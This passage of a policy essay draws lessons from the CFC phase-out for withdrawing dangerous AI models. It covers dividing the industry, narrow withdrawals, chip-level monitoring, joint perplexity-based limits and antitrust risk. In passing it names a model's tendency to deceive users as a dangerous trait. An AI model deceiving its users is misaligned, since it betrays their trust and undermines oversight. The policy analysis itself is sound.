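Dugoua tested this account by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 likely CFC substitutes. There were few before 1987, and their number was not rising. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, relative to a group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method, which uses a weighted mix of those chemicals as a closer comparison, gave increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually, but if companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them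 as soon as governments signed.

Falkner warns against seeing regulation as the main force behind new technology. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before there was a treaty. Later, what companies decided to develop influenced how quickly governments tightened the limits.

These accounts can be reconciled. Chemists had known most of the substitute molecules for decades, but companies had not yet learned to make them cheaply or finished testing their toxicity. DuPont wrote in September 1986 that it could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years if it had the incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away. With a treaty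 in place, companies moved faster than these estimates. In 1988, observers expected no commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading refrigerant substitute, before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

So DuPont could change sides before it had a finished substitute, as long as it had good reason to believe it could make one. Dugoua's results support this, though they cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the alarming discoveries of 1988, which came only months later and made stricter rules likely.

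### How far AI resembles CFCs

The table compares the two cases, with rough judgements for AI.

| Condition in the CFC case | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| A few companies dominated production | Mostly, although open-weight models are harder to control |
| The product earned little profit | No, because leading models bring in most of their makers' revenue |
| The same companies could sell a more profitable substitute | Possibly, if customers would pay more for a safer model |
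| Most users could switch cheaply | Some could, but not those who have rebuilt their work around one system |
| Scientists could measure the harm as it developed | Partly for present harms, hardly at all for a future catastrophe |
| Companies expected harsher rules if they resisted | From the US executive, perhaps, but much less from Congress |
| Trade restrictions stopped outsiders from taking the market | Not at present |
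| Companies had years to make the change | Not if the danger is imminent |

The biggest difference from the CFC case may be that AI has no recognizable substitute. A chemist can tell from a molecule's formula whether it contains chlorine, but no comparable test shows that an AI model is safe, so every company could present its own model as the safe alternative. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the CFC case would be repeated even for climate change, because the costs of preventing climate change would be concentrated. The costs of withdrawing a leading AI system would be concentrated too.

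Governments could still make a safer model more profitable, for instance by announcing that after a certain date they would permit only systems that passed a specified test. The company most likely to pass would have a reason to support the rule, much as DuPont did. But it would also have a reason to lobby for a test that suited its model, whether or not the test detected the danger. For cases where no company has a substitute to sell, *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) suggests giving the losers a similar incentive by compensating them.

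### Separating the industry's money from its jobs

Callander proposes keeping the AI industry's money, jobs and public appeal in different companies, to divide the industry before a withdrawal becomes necessary. One way to do this is through the choice of whom to regulate. Callander argues that how the industry divides will depend on whether rules apply to the makers of language models or to the companies that build applications on them.

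A company that sells software to law firms might rent language models from three makers. If the government withdrew one of the models, the company might lose a few weeks testing another. If the maker of that model owned the company and allowed it to use no other, the same withdrawal could shut the company down. Separate ownership of application companies and model makers would therefore weaken opposition to the withdrawal of one model, provided that the application companies could switch. It would do much less to weaken opposition to the withdrawal of all three.

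The history of CFCs suggests that separate ownership may not stop a supplier and its customers from allying against restrictions, but it leaves the customers free to break away later. DuPont did not own the companies that bought its CFCs, but it formed an alliance with them in 1980 because both would have lost from new restrictions. Once a phase-out looked certain, its customers in the electronics industry pursued their own interests and took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

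Callander also hopes that divided companies would reveal more of what they know. That hope is less secure, because the same chapter cites a model by Callander and Li (2024) in which competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get companies' private information about harm. A government that split up the industry might therefore face weaker opponents but know less about the danger. Callander does not explain which effect would be larger.

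### Leaving safer systems in use

A government can reduce the number of losers by withdrawing only the dangerous system, much as Barnett would leave safe existing models in use while governments restrained new ones.

When an AI system is withdrawn, each user loses the difference in value between that system and the best one left. Suppose a new model is worth $300 a year to a user and an older, safer one is worth $270. Withdrawing only the new model costs the user $30 a year, while withdrawing both costs $300. The maker also loses less if it sells both models.

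A system may be valuable because of the same ability that makes it dangerous. If the new model were worth $3,000 a year because it could do much of a programmer's work, the user would lose $2,730 by going back to the old one. A model with that ability might also be very good at finding ways into other people's computers. The narrow approach therefore works best when the danger comes from a trait users do not value, such as a tendency to deceive them.

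It also requires governments to decide which systems are safe enough to keep. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after modification. A model that was very good at AI research could qualify even if it had never harmed anyone. Under this definition, a withdrawal that began with one model might have to include its closest substitutes, and their makers would then join the opposition.

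Enforcement can widen the withdrawal further. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would need to detect forbidden uses or check that computer chips were running only approved models, even in quite small clusters. Barnett says the technology for this still has to advance beyond prototypes. If states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, and users would lose the safe systems too. A government that wants the option of a narrow withdrawal therefore has to fund monitoring technology in advance.

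### Limits that labs adopt together

An AI company that limits its own systems risks losing customers to rivals that do not. Suppose a limit would cost each of two labs $2 billion if both observed it, and each valued the reduction in risk at $3 billion. Both would be better off with the limit, but if a lab would lose $6 billion by observing it alone, neither would want to go first.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

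They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word in a passage a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. If it improves and gives each word a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit would forbid labs from going below a certain perplexity without better safeguards.

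Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This could make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

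The exchange is encouraging because two fierce competitors discussed limits in public and one of them shared data. But they have not agreed on a limit, and the proposal would not take an existing product out of use. Labs would probably find it much harder to jointly promise to withdraw systems their customers already depended on. A joint withdrawal would also lose the advantage of dividing the industry, since every lab would give something up and none would gain the others' customers.

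Antitrust law is another obstacle. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

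The suit only alleges an agreement, and similar speeches by several executives are fairly weak evidence of one. A written limit would be much stronger evidence, so labs that signed one without legal protection would take a greater risk. American law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, but it is far stricter about agreements to restrict what they sell. It is therefore legally safer for AI companies to work together to oppose a withdrawal than to carry one out.

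They could avoid much of this risk by jointly asking the government to impose a limit on all of them. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments similarly set the limits, so producers did not have to rely on a private agreement. In late 1987 and early 1988, 13 CFC producers also began to pool tests of the toxicity and environmental effects of CFC substitutes, while still competing to sell the substitutes. AI labs could share safety tests on similar terms.

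If only one government limited AI, foreign companies could still take customers from its domestic companies. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions reduced that problem for CFCs, but customs officers can inspect a shipment of chemicals more easily than they can stop someone from downloading an open-weight model.
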